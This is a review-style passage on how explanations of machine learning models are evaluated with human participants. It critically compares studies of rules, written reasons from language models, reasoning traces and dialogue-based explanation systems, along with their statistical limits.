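The most careful comparison of these measures for rules is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). The researchers invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. One group saw rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group saw two past situations, one on each side of that boundary. A third group saw only the advice.

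In the first experiment, 45 healthy people imagined that they had diabetes. They worked through 18 practice situations, each with three facts about the day, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature. They then saw 30 new situations and, for each, predicted the system's advice and picked the fact they thought had decided it.

Rules clearly helped people name the decisive factor, but they did not significantly improve predictions of the advice (p = 0.264). The paper prints the same F statistic for both results. The one for predictions must be a misprint, because a value that high would be highly significant. Past examples helped with neither task. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that the situations were too intuitive. People with no explanation already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. In conversations afterwards, most participants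 who had seen explanations said they had difficulty applying them to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could probably detect only a large effect on prediction. The results are still informative because the same people showed a large effect on one comprehension measure and no clear effect on the other. Similarly, a doctor could learn that the model uses chest pain without learning which combinations of findings change its answer.

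People who saw rules also rated their own understanding of the system higher than people who saw no explanation did. But these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.01), and their weak correlation with naming the factor (0.19) could be due to chance. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 for prediction and somewhat higher for naming the factor. Even so, the ratings are a poor substitute for either test.

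The second experiment used 45 new participants and a system that made mistakes because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it treated only temperatures above 31 degrees as a reason for a higher dose, when the correct limit was 26. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had chosen correctly, so an attentive reader of the rules could have worked out that the advice was unreliable between 26 and 31 degrees.

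Rules and past examples both made people follow the advice more often. The effect of rules was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded one participant who had followed the advice just a third of the time. The effect of past examples was much clearer. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

The published measure counts right and wrong advice together, but some arithmetic can separate them. There were two possible doses, so rejecting wrong advice always gave the correct one. The system was right two-thirds of the time, which means 10 of the 30 test situations came with wrong advice. Then

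wrong advice followed = (all advice followed − correct decisions + 10) / 2

If people follow four more pieces of advice but make the same number of correct decisions, two of those four were wrong. The groups with explanations made slightly more correct decisions, so less than half of the extra advice they followed may have been wrong. Either way, the rules did not help people recognize the system's mistakes, which was the help they most needed.

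Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, and each cited only the most relevant fact. Real methods produce messier rules, so these results may overstate how well people would understand them.

### Rule length and reading time

Developers of rule methods usually assume that shorter rules are easier to understand. For example, MUSE, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, penalizes every condition. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They recruited 600 people for six online experiments about aliens, a subject chosen so that nobody could use prior knowledge.

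Each participant saw a set of rules, a recommendation and facts about an alien, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The recommendations were meals in half of the experiments and medicines in the other half. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), the length of each output, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts, which are intermediate definitions. For instance, one line might define "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news, and a later line might recommend fruit and grains on windy weekends.

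Each additional line slowed people by about 3.8 seconds in the meal version and 3.3 seconds in the medical version, so going from two lines to ten added around half a minute. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds in the meal version and 4.6 in the medical version. Narayanan and colleagues expected defining a concept separately to save time compared with spelling out its meaning inside the rule, but it added 15 seconds in one version and 12 in the other. Each repetition of a condition added only a little over two seconds.

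The effects on accuracy were much weaker. After a correction for the 30 statistical tests, only two effects remained significant, both in the medical version. More lines led to more errors, while more new concepts led to fewer. The researchers suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people slow down and think.

The design made large effects on accuracy unlikely. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the analysis excluded everyone who had failed the practice questions, leaving 452 of the 600. People who are able and willing to do the task should mostly respond to added difficulty by taking longer. A busy doctor might take no extra time and make more mistakes instead.

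The arrangement of the rules can matter too. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked 33 people five questions each about rules describing a network that predicts depression. A typical question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to get the answer "healthy", and if not, what else had to be true. Each person saw rules from MUSE, from an earlier method for unordered sets, or from a method for ordered lists. In a second study, 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE rules grouped by the features in each question.

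| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, grouped to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Unordered set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Ordered list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

People were slowest with the ordered list, which makes sense because they had to rule out every earlier rule before using a later one. The differences in accuracy are less certain. If the 33 people were split evenly among the formats, each format received 55 answers, and people using MUSE gave about six more correct answers than those using the ordered list.

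The researchers scored these answers against the rules, not the network. Suppose the rules match the network for 80% of patients and a reader applies them correctly 94.5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader will predict the network's answer for about 77% of patients. A high score shows that people can use the explanation, but what they learn about the network also depends on the rules' fidelity to it.

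In a third study, all 12 participants said in a survey that they preferred MUSE to LIME for answering such questions. However, the task suited rules from the start. Early discussions had suggested that the questions were almost impossible to answer with LIME, because it does not specify which patients each of its local models covers.

### When people prefer the longer rule

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, question the assumption that people find shorter rules more convincing. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when applying a rule to new cases.

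Their mushroom data show why the two might diverge. One rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 mushrooms without a mistake. Another requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it covers 2,192 without a mistake. The short rule is easier to apply, but the long one describes the mushroom more fully, and a reader may feel that it gives more reasons. Similarly, an older study they cite found that doctors rejected a decision tree's rules for being too short.

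Fürnkranz and colleagues asked online participants which of two rules was more plausible, a short one or a long one that covered a similar number of cases. Across 1,002 judgements, people tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and about the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents and films.

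Part of this preference may come from a misreading of "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each added condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. A doctor who made this mistake with the heart patient's rule would apply it to anyone with non-anginal pain, including patients whose exercise test brings on angina.

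The researchers repeated the experiment with screening questions that people could pass only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the share of people excluded for failing the screening also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so their understanding of "and" might not be the only reason for the change.

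People also paid little attention to how much data supported a rule. In one pair, a rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer rule was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is far less certain, since its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 65%. When participants saw such figures, they preferred rules with higher percentages, but the number of films each percentage was based on had no clear effect.

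The number of conditions is therefore a fair estimate of how long people will take to read a rule, but a weak predictor of how many mistakes they will make. It can even favour explanations that people are less likely to accept. It also doesn't account for separate definitions and the order of the rules, which can slow readers down as much as length does. None of these experiments tested whether people with shorter rules predict the model better, which a measure of comprehensibility should indicate.

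### Reading too much into an explanation

A reader can understand everything in an explanation and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) measured this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

Participants saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease: a chart of how important each feature is overall, a chart of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual in words, and the model itself. The model was either a decision tree or a weighted sum. All the explanations were completely faithful, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader.

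For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true or false, but not the other. For instance, a chart of overall importance shows that a model relies heavily on body mass index, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on what it contained | Correct on what it left out |
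|---|---|---|
| Chart of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual in words | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the regression coefficients in the paper. Guessing would have given 33%, so people did worse than chance on three of the four explanations. The two charts were the easiest to understand, and people also rated them as easier, but the charts misled readers more often than the counterfactual did.

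People who were right about what an explanation contained were more confident than those who were wrong. But people who were right about what it left out were less confident than those who were wrong, and this difference was significant for the importance chart and the model itself. People who did well on the stated information were no better than others at recognizing what was missing.

Some of these mistakes may come from participants' prior knowledge rather than from the explanations. A participant who agrees that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk of diabetes might just be using common medical knowledge. That is often a sensible way to guess what a model does, but it is a mistake to think the explanation established the guess. Xuan and colleagues could have estimated how common this was by having some people judge the same statements without an explanation.

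Their method would suit rules and written reasons well, though the only explanation of either kind they tested was a decision tree, which amounts to a set of rules. For the heart patient's rule, one statement could be that a man with typical angina would get the answer "heart disease". The rule doesn't settle whether this is true, because it applies only to people with non-anginal pain. For the written reason, a statement could be that the model would have answered differently if the patient's blood pressure had been high. Tests that cover only what an explanation contains would not catch people who wrongly infer either statement from it.

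### Better ratings without better decisions

Few experiments compare many forms of explanation on one task. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did so with 286 people, who answered 14 multiple-choice questions about short everyday scenarios with advice from a virtual robot. The robot was wrong on five of them. One group saw no explanation, and seven groups each saw a different kind:

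- a sentence naming the most relevant feature
- a counterfactual in words
- a decision tree
- similar past cases
- a score for each feature
- a probability for each answer
- the share of experts who had chosen each answer

Afterwards, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how well they understood the explanations and could use them. Counterfactuals scored highest, at 177 points, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for probabilities. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how often they followed the robot, or how long they took.

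Silva and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that explainability improves performance. Only the comparison between randomly assigned groups can show an effect of the explanations, and it found none. People who gave higher ratings did answer slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.15), but participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so people who were doing well may have rated the explanations more highly for that reason.

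The lack of a difference does not prove that the forms are equally useful. Each group had about 36 people. The scenarios needed only common sense, so many participants could have answered without help. The researchers also wrote all the explanations themselves, including those that supported the robot's answer when it was wrong. An explanation from a real model might instead contain a clue that the answer was wrong.

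### Written reasons for right and wrong answers

Language models can argue fluently for a wrong answer, so experiments on written reasons need to include plenty of wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

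Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
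| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and people who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. But people who saw traces accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted far more of the right ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both sides.

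The researchers' own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest when participants saw only the answer, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with one-sided arguments, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. On problems they said they could not solve, participants judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a trace. The traces apparently contained some usable evidence, even for people who could not check the solution.

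Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, which is too few to rank the explanations. Showing people arguments for and against an answer lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with showing the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from a 21-point fall to a 7-point rise. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgements.

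The ranking also depends on how often the model is right. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people who saw both sides judged 60.4% correctly, compared with 58.3% for those who saw one-sided arguments. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, one-sided arguments would lead to about 71% correct judgements and two-sided ones to 66%. People would probably trust a better model more, though, and they could reach 90% by accepting every answer. A hospital with an accurate model might therefore see higher overall accuracy with the more persuasive explanation, while its doctors missed more of the model's rare mistakes.

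The results of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) are more favourable to written reasons. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an explanation from a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, so people still corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers. Explanations from experts helped much less (68.3% and 36.2%).

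One plausible reason for the better result is that LSAT questions test reasoning about a passage, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, chose problems that their participants could not check. Written reasons may be most useful when they point people to evidence they can check. If so, a reason that refers to the heart patient's exercise test should help a doctor more than a general remark about cardiology.

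The 2025 findings of Kim and colleagues fit this account. As Palod and colleagues summarize them, explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can check a source, and they can recognize an inconsistency as a sign of error without any expertise.

### Finding the flaw in the reasoning

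Besides accepting wrong answers, people may accept bad reasoning because the answer seems right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read chains of reasoning with known errors. Their trust in the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed with the verdict also noticed fewer errors, and missing steps were the hardest errors to find.

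This is a problem for any evaluation that asks doctors to judge a written reason by reading it. The reason given for the heart patient leaves his age off the list of main factors, and a doctor who already thinks the patient is healthy has little cause to look for what is missing. Readers are also generally poor judges of faithfulness. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

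Errors are harder to find in long explanations. In a small preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in reasoning traces described them as too long and repetitive, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked the initial plan, some went to the key assumptions, and some took repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several searched the web or relied on their own knowledge, so they were not using the explanation alone.

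*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that readers felt they understood the reasoning less well from raw traces than from summaries of the traces or explanations written afterwards. The raw traces, from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, scored 3.46, compared with 4.55 for the summaries and 4.27 for the explanations.

### Where ratings and behaviour disagree

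Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. A developer who chose by these ratings would pick one-sided arguments, even though participants accepted wrong answers most often when shown them. The arguments that people rated as most informative about the model's reasoning could not have been part of it, because a different language model wrote them after the answer was produced.

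Within the trace group, people judged answers more accurately when they did not find the trace helpful. In those cases they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. An unhelpful-looking trace may have been a useful warning, because the model's reasoning is more likely to ramble when it is going wrong.

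Ratings and decisions sometimes agree. In the LSAT experiment, the language model's explanations received the best ratings and led to the best performance. But nobody could have known their effect on performance from the ratings alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, notes that measures that make people deliberate can reduce reliance on wrong advice, even though people like these measures less.

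Ratings still suit some questions, such as whether doctors would be willing to read an explanation. Comprehension tests are better for finding out why an explanation fails. If doctors who see the rule still follow wrong advice, a prediction test can show whether they misunderstood the model or understood it but could not tell that it was wrong. Decision tasks measure the outcome that matters most to patients, but their results depend on how often the model is wrong, how much the participants already know, and whether they can check the model's reasons.

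Researchers would learn more by giving the same people both a comprehension test and a decision task. Van der Waa and colleagues used separate groups, so their results can't show whether the people who understood the rules best were also the ones who rejected the wrong advice.

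## Testing explanations given in dialogue

In the experiments on rules and written reasons, everyone in a group read the same explanation. In a dialogue, the explanation depends on each person's questions, so evaluators have more to check. The system may misunderstand a question, or understand it but describe the model incorrectly. Two answers that each look fine may contradict each other. A user who gets correct and consistent answers may still misunderstand the model.

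The heart patient shows how that last failure can happen. Suppose that, for men of his age with his other findings, the model changes its answer only if blood pressure and cholesterol are both high. The doctor asks which finding counted most, and the system names the type of chest pain. The doctor then asks whether high blood pressure would have changed the answer, and the system says no. It gives the same reply when asked about high cholesterol. All three answers are true, so an evaluator who checks them one at a time will mark them all correct. But the doctor will probably conclude that the model ignores blood pressure and cholesterol, and will expect "no heart disease" for a patient with high levels of both.

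Questions that change one finding at a time can't reveal this. A record with n yes-or-no findings has 2ⁿ versions, and the original and its single changes cover only n + 1 of them. With six findings, that is 7 out of 64. The system could prevent the mistake by saying, without being asked, that changing the two findings together would change the answer, but a test that scores only replies to questions would not count this.

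### Understanding the question

TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the system that later work most often builds on. A fine-tuned language model translates the user's question into a short program made of fixed operations. For example, "Would high blood pressure have changed his answer?" might become a program that selects the patient, sets his blood pressure to high and runs the model being explained. Ordinary code executes the program, and a template turns the result into a sentence. For follow-up questions, the system has operations that reuse the previous selection or operation.

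Slack and colleagues scored the translation by exact match, so a program counted as correct only if it was identical to a reference program for the same question. This is strict, since a different program can produce the same result. The test was also lenient because each question stood alone, whereas a doctor might follow one question with "And cholesterol?", which can't be understood without the question before it.

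In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a conversation in which TalkToModel misinterprets the word "it" and the user reaches the wrong conclusion. They replaced TalkToModel's translator and templates with one language model that chooses among 11 functions, such as predicting the output for a changed record. The language model chose the right function for 86% of 462 isolated questions, 88% of 26 questions in short conversations, and 92.5% and 96% of the questions in two sets of longer conversations.

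Context seems to help the model understand what users want, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the 26 questions runs from about 71% to 96%, and the longer conversations contain only 71 questions in total. GPT-5.1 wrote those conversations, and for some of them its prompt listed the 11 functions, so the questions were bound to suit the system.

The published accuracy also measures only whether the system chose the right function. Questions about high blood pressure and high cholesterol require the same function, so a system that confused the two would still be scored as correct. Evaluators should also score the details passed to the function, because a doctor's questions often differ only in those details.

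When a dialogue system misunderstands questions, users can have more trouble finding answers. Thirty laypeople used both versions of TalkToModel, in random order, to answer nine multiple-choice questions about diabetes data and a model trained on them. Both versions used the same model and explanation methods. People answered 59.0% of the questions correctly with the original version and 92.1% with the new one, which also took about half as many turns per correct answer. The questions were about information the system could supply, so the experiment mainly shows that people could find it, not that they could then predict the model's outputs on their own.

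### Matching each answer to the model

An answer can be wrong about the model either because the explanation method is wrong or because the system misreports the method's output. The earlier tests of maps, rules and counterfactuals apply unchanged to the method. To test the reporting, Nguyen and colleagues compared answers with the function output they were based on, and judged 93.6% of the answers faithful in one domain and 91.5% in the other.

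Those rates are good for one answer and less good for a conversation. If each answer has a 92% chance of being faithful and the errors are independent, then

P(all k answers are faithful) = 0.92ᵏ

which is 78% for three answers and 43% for ten. Real errors probably cluster in certain kinds of question, which would leave more conversations free of them. Still, a developer should report the share of conversations without a false answer as well as the rate per answer.

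Templates rarely misreport a result, but they can be stiff and hard to follow. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared template answers with answers from a GPT-4 model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). The model rewrote the system's reply in 20 exchanges from real conversations about credit and diabetes predictions, using the original explanation and the dialogue so far. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5, though technical faults left many raters with incomplete sets.

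| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups clearly preferred the language model's answers on the first three qualities. Experts rated them significantly lower on factual correctness. According to the abstract, laypeople rated them more accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

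The worst answers were about attribution scores, where the experts' average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.55 to 2.35. The original system had flipped its bar chart so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes interpreted the bars in the usual way. A chatbot could make a similar mistake with the heart patient's map, where non-anginal pain has a score of −0.30. It could quote the score correctly in a fluent sentence but say that this type of pain counted against him, when it counted in his favour.

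Ratings are a poor way to catch such errors. Agreement about factual correctness was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. A computer can check most of these facts without raters, including whether the feature an answer names has the highest score and in which direction it pushes the prediction.

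### Answers that contradict each other

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether answers that depended on context made sensible use of earlier turns. In the two domains, 90.9% and 94.7% of these answers did. This check comes close to testing consistency, but an answer can refer correctly to an earlier question and still contradict the answer to that question.

A system's answers can contradict each other even when every calculation is right, because different answers come from different methods. One experimental system, described below, presented anchors as statements that the prediction "will stay the same" if certain conditions hold, but anchors allow some exceptions. If the doctor then asks about one of these exceptions, the system will correctly report that the prediction changes. This contradicts the first answer, and the doctor can't tell that the first answer should have said "will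 usually stay the same".

An evaluator can look for contradictions by asking pairs of questions whose answers constrain each other. For example, if the system's answer to one question is that changing blood pressure alone would never alter the result, none of its counterfactuals should change only blood pressure. The score is the share of pairs with compatible answers. For chatbots that write their answers without running any code, the evaluator can also repeat a question ten turns later, and run each conversation several times to distinguish contradictions from random variation.

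### True facts about something else

Some systems mix explanations of the model with general knowledge, which is another way true statements can mislead. In 2025, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, in *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, built a dialogue system that could add facts about lending or diabetes that they had checked and edited by hand. For example, after naming the user's checking account as the most influential feature, it might add that lenders like to see income paid directly into the account. This may be true of lenders, but it isn't evidence of how the model works.

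The researchers trained one pair of models on correct data and another on the same data with every label reversed. Eighty people each had a dialogue about credit and one about diabetes. Users who asked for background facts agreed more with the reversed credit model's decisions (4.15 out of 5) than users who did not (3.30).

The result is consistent with the worry that true statements can lend credibility to a bad model, but the evidence is weak. Only 13 dialogues included the facts, compared with 27 that did not, and people who asked for background may already have been more receptive. There was no such difference for the diabetes model with reversed labels. The credit result remains statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons, but the study made 12 comparisons of this type, and the result would not be significant after correcting for all of them.

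Another finding is better supported, because every user had one dialogue with background facts available and one without. Users saw counterfactuals in 36% of the dialogues with facts available and 71% of those without. Counterfactuals do describe the model, so the facts seem to have displaced better evidence. Part of the difference came from the system's design, though, because it proposed a counterfactual when it had no fact to offer.

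The paper's sample dialogue also contains an irrelevant answer. A user asks how the length of a loan affects the chance of approval, and the system replies with a remark about loan purposes. The remark would pass a fact-check, so relevance needs to be scored separately from accuracy.

### Do people understand the model better afterwards?

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, reports the clearest positive result. Participants learned about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They first classified ten people by intuition. In the learning phase, they studied ten more cases with explanations and, after each one, predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the original ten people without help.

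One group read a static report with all the explanations. The other group clicked on questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window. Participants could not type their own questions, so misinterpreted questions could not affect the results, and any difference between the groups had to come from letting participants choose what to read and at what pace.

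The group that clicked on questions predicted the model better in the final test than the group that read the static report (p = 0.004). The published statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the first group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the second about 65% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, so a questionnaire would have missed the benefit.

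Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, which is a reason for some caution about the results. They excluded, among others, people who had justified their final answers with a meaningless attribute planted in the data. These people may have understood the model badly, and removing them after the lesson can distort a comparison of what the lesson taught. The remaining groups were almost equal in size (54 and 53), which is mildly reassuring.

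Within the question group, people who asked more about individual features understood the model better (correlation 0.51). The best performers usually began by asking about the most important features, then tried changing one feature at a time. People who are good at such tasks may also ask better questions, so the best performers might have done well anyway. Both the best and the worst performers rated questions about single changes as the least useful, although the best performers used them a lot.

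### More conversation and more misplaced agreement

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found much less benefit. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right on seven. The researchers split them into five groups of about 61. One group saw no explanation, the second saw a dashboard with five types of explanation, and the third used a chat with buttons for the same five. The fourth used a version of that chat that steered people back to their own reasons, and the fifth had a free-form chat with GPT-4, which could call the same explanation methods. The table leaves out the steered chat, whose results were close to those of the chat with buttons.

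| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat with buttons | Chat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

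Neither understanding nor trust differed significantly between the conversational interface and the dashboard, although the abstract reports that both were higher with the conversational interface. The effect on reliance is much clearer. Every kind of explanation made people give up correct answers more often, and the chat with GPT-4 was significantly worse than the dashboard. People who used the chat spent almost three times as long as those with no explanation, made about as many correct decisions, and would have done better by following the AI every time.

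People who chatted with GPT-4 also scored worst on the study's objective measure of understanding. Participants named the three features that mattered most to their own decision, and the researchers compared these with the features that mattered most to the model. This measure is questionable because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. But this group accepted the model's advice about as often as the other groups did, so their low scores suggest that they deferred to the model more than they understood it.

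He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand a mechanism better than they do. A fluent conversation could strengthen that belief. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't compare how much people thought they knew with how well they could predict the model.

### Free questions and fixed ones

In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people could ask any question about attribution maps of pictures. Sixty people without a background in explainable AI talked to a specially trained model called EMCEE or to the standard model it was based on, or studied the material alone, for 15 minutes. Before and after, they looked at the maps of three image classifiers and picked the classifier they thought was most accurate.

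| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Studied alone | 45% | 47% |
| Standard model | 46% | 54% |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% |

These are averages over four types of map, with only five people for each combination of group and map type. The change over time differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007).

It is less clear what people learned. All three classifiers gave the same answers for the test pictures, so participants could only compare the maps, and the researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking maps. Participants could therefore do well by knowing what a good map looks like. That skill is useful, but it could fail badly with a classifier that has sensible-looking maps but makes poor predictions.

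Many of the 358 questions people asked weren't about the classifier. Of these, 87 were about basic terms such as "deep learning model", and 168 were about the explanations they were shown, including how the methods work. In a sample of 30 EMCEE answers, raters judged about one in six to be factually wrong. People still improved on average, so a conversation can teach them something while also giving them some false beliefs, which a test that only measures improvement won't find.

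*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that compared a chatbot with written answers to fixed questions. The 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a deliberately poor model, which, for instance, predicted more rentals in strong wind. Everyone saw curves showing how each feature affected the prediction. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then took the tests without the chatbot or written answers.

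| | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about how the model behaves | 50% | 47% |
| Correct about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in their own predictions (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups had a lower average error than the model's 120.6, but every participant had assistance, so we can't tell whether it contributed to this. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result. That is too confident, because the 95% interval for questions about how the model behaves runs from about 9 points worse with the chatbot to 15 points better.

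They suggest that the chatbot might not have helped because people made little use of it, the task may have been too simple to raise many questions, and the curves already showed exactly how the model worked.

### Why the results differ

The results depend largely on what the interactive explanations were compared with. They did better than a long report or studying alone, but showed no clear advantage over a dashboard with tabs or a list of fixed questions, both of which let people look up what they want. Mindlin and colleagues' chat window, with its clickable questions, was arguably closer to the dashboard of He and colleagues than to a free conversation. If so, the two experiments don't conflict. People may benefit from choosing one piece of information at a time but gain little more from phrasing their own questions.

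The experiments also measured different things. Predicting the model's behavior from memory, finding an answer while the system is available, comparing maps and deciding about a loan each require different knowledge. This matters because people can spend longer with explanations and agree with the AI more without making better decisions, as He and colleagues show most clearly.

An additional control group, in which each person reads the transcript of somebody else's conversation, would help to separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the information in the answers. If these readers predicted the model's behavior as well as the people who had asked the questions, the benefit would come from the content, and a good report could reproduce it. If they did worse, choosing the questions would itself be part of the benefit.

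### Correcting a misreading

In a conversation, a system can notice and correct a misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues examined whether this happens. In their interviews, participants who had misread an explanation then got access to further explanations through a dashboard and through a conversational system that matched each question to a suitable explanation method. Neither reliably corrected the mistake, and the new information answered participants' next question without changing their earlier belief.

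Suppose a doctor sees a score of −0.05 for normal blood pressure on the attribution map and concludes that blood pressure hardly affects the model's prediction. If the doctor asks how important blood pressure is, an ordinary conversational system will show the same small score. This answer is correct but reinforces the misunderstanding, because the score measures the effect of this man's normal reading, not the effect a high reading would have.

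Xuan and colleagues' Explanation Navigator is meant to catch this. It compares what the user wants to know with what the current explanation can support. If the explanation can't answer the question, the Navigator says so, explains why the user's conclusion doesn't follow, and only then provides an explanation that can. The doctor would first learn that the score can't answer the question, and then see the model's output for a patient with high blood pressure.

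The researchers tested the Navigator in an online study with 316 participants, using attribution scores and curves that show how a prediction changes with one feature. As in their earlier experiment with charts, they scored stated and missing information separately. The Navigator significantly improved participants' recognition of unsupported conclusions for both types of explanation.

This is the best evidence so far that dialogue can respond to a particular person's mistake, which a static explanation can't easily do. But the evidence is about understanding explanations, not about making better decisions. The Navigator also has to detect the mistake from what the user types, so it can't help someone who draws a false conclusion and closes the window without mentioning it.

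### Timing and history

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, a position paper without new data, Mathur and Desai argue that researchers can't judge a conversational explanation by having people rate it in isolation, because the same words can help or fail depending on when they are said and what was said before. They want evaluators to study the whole exchange, including follow-up questions and attempts to repair a misunderstanding.

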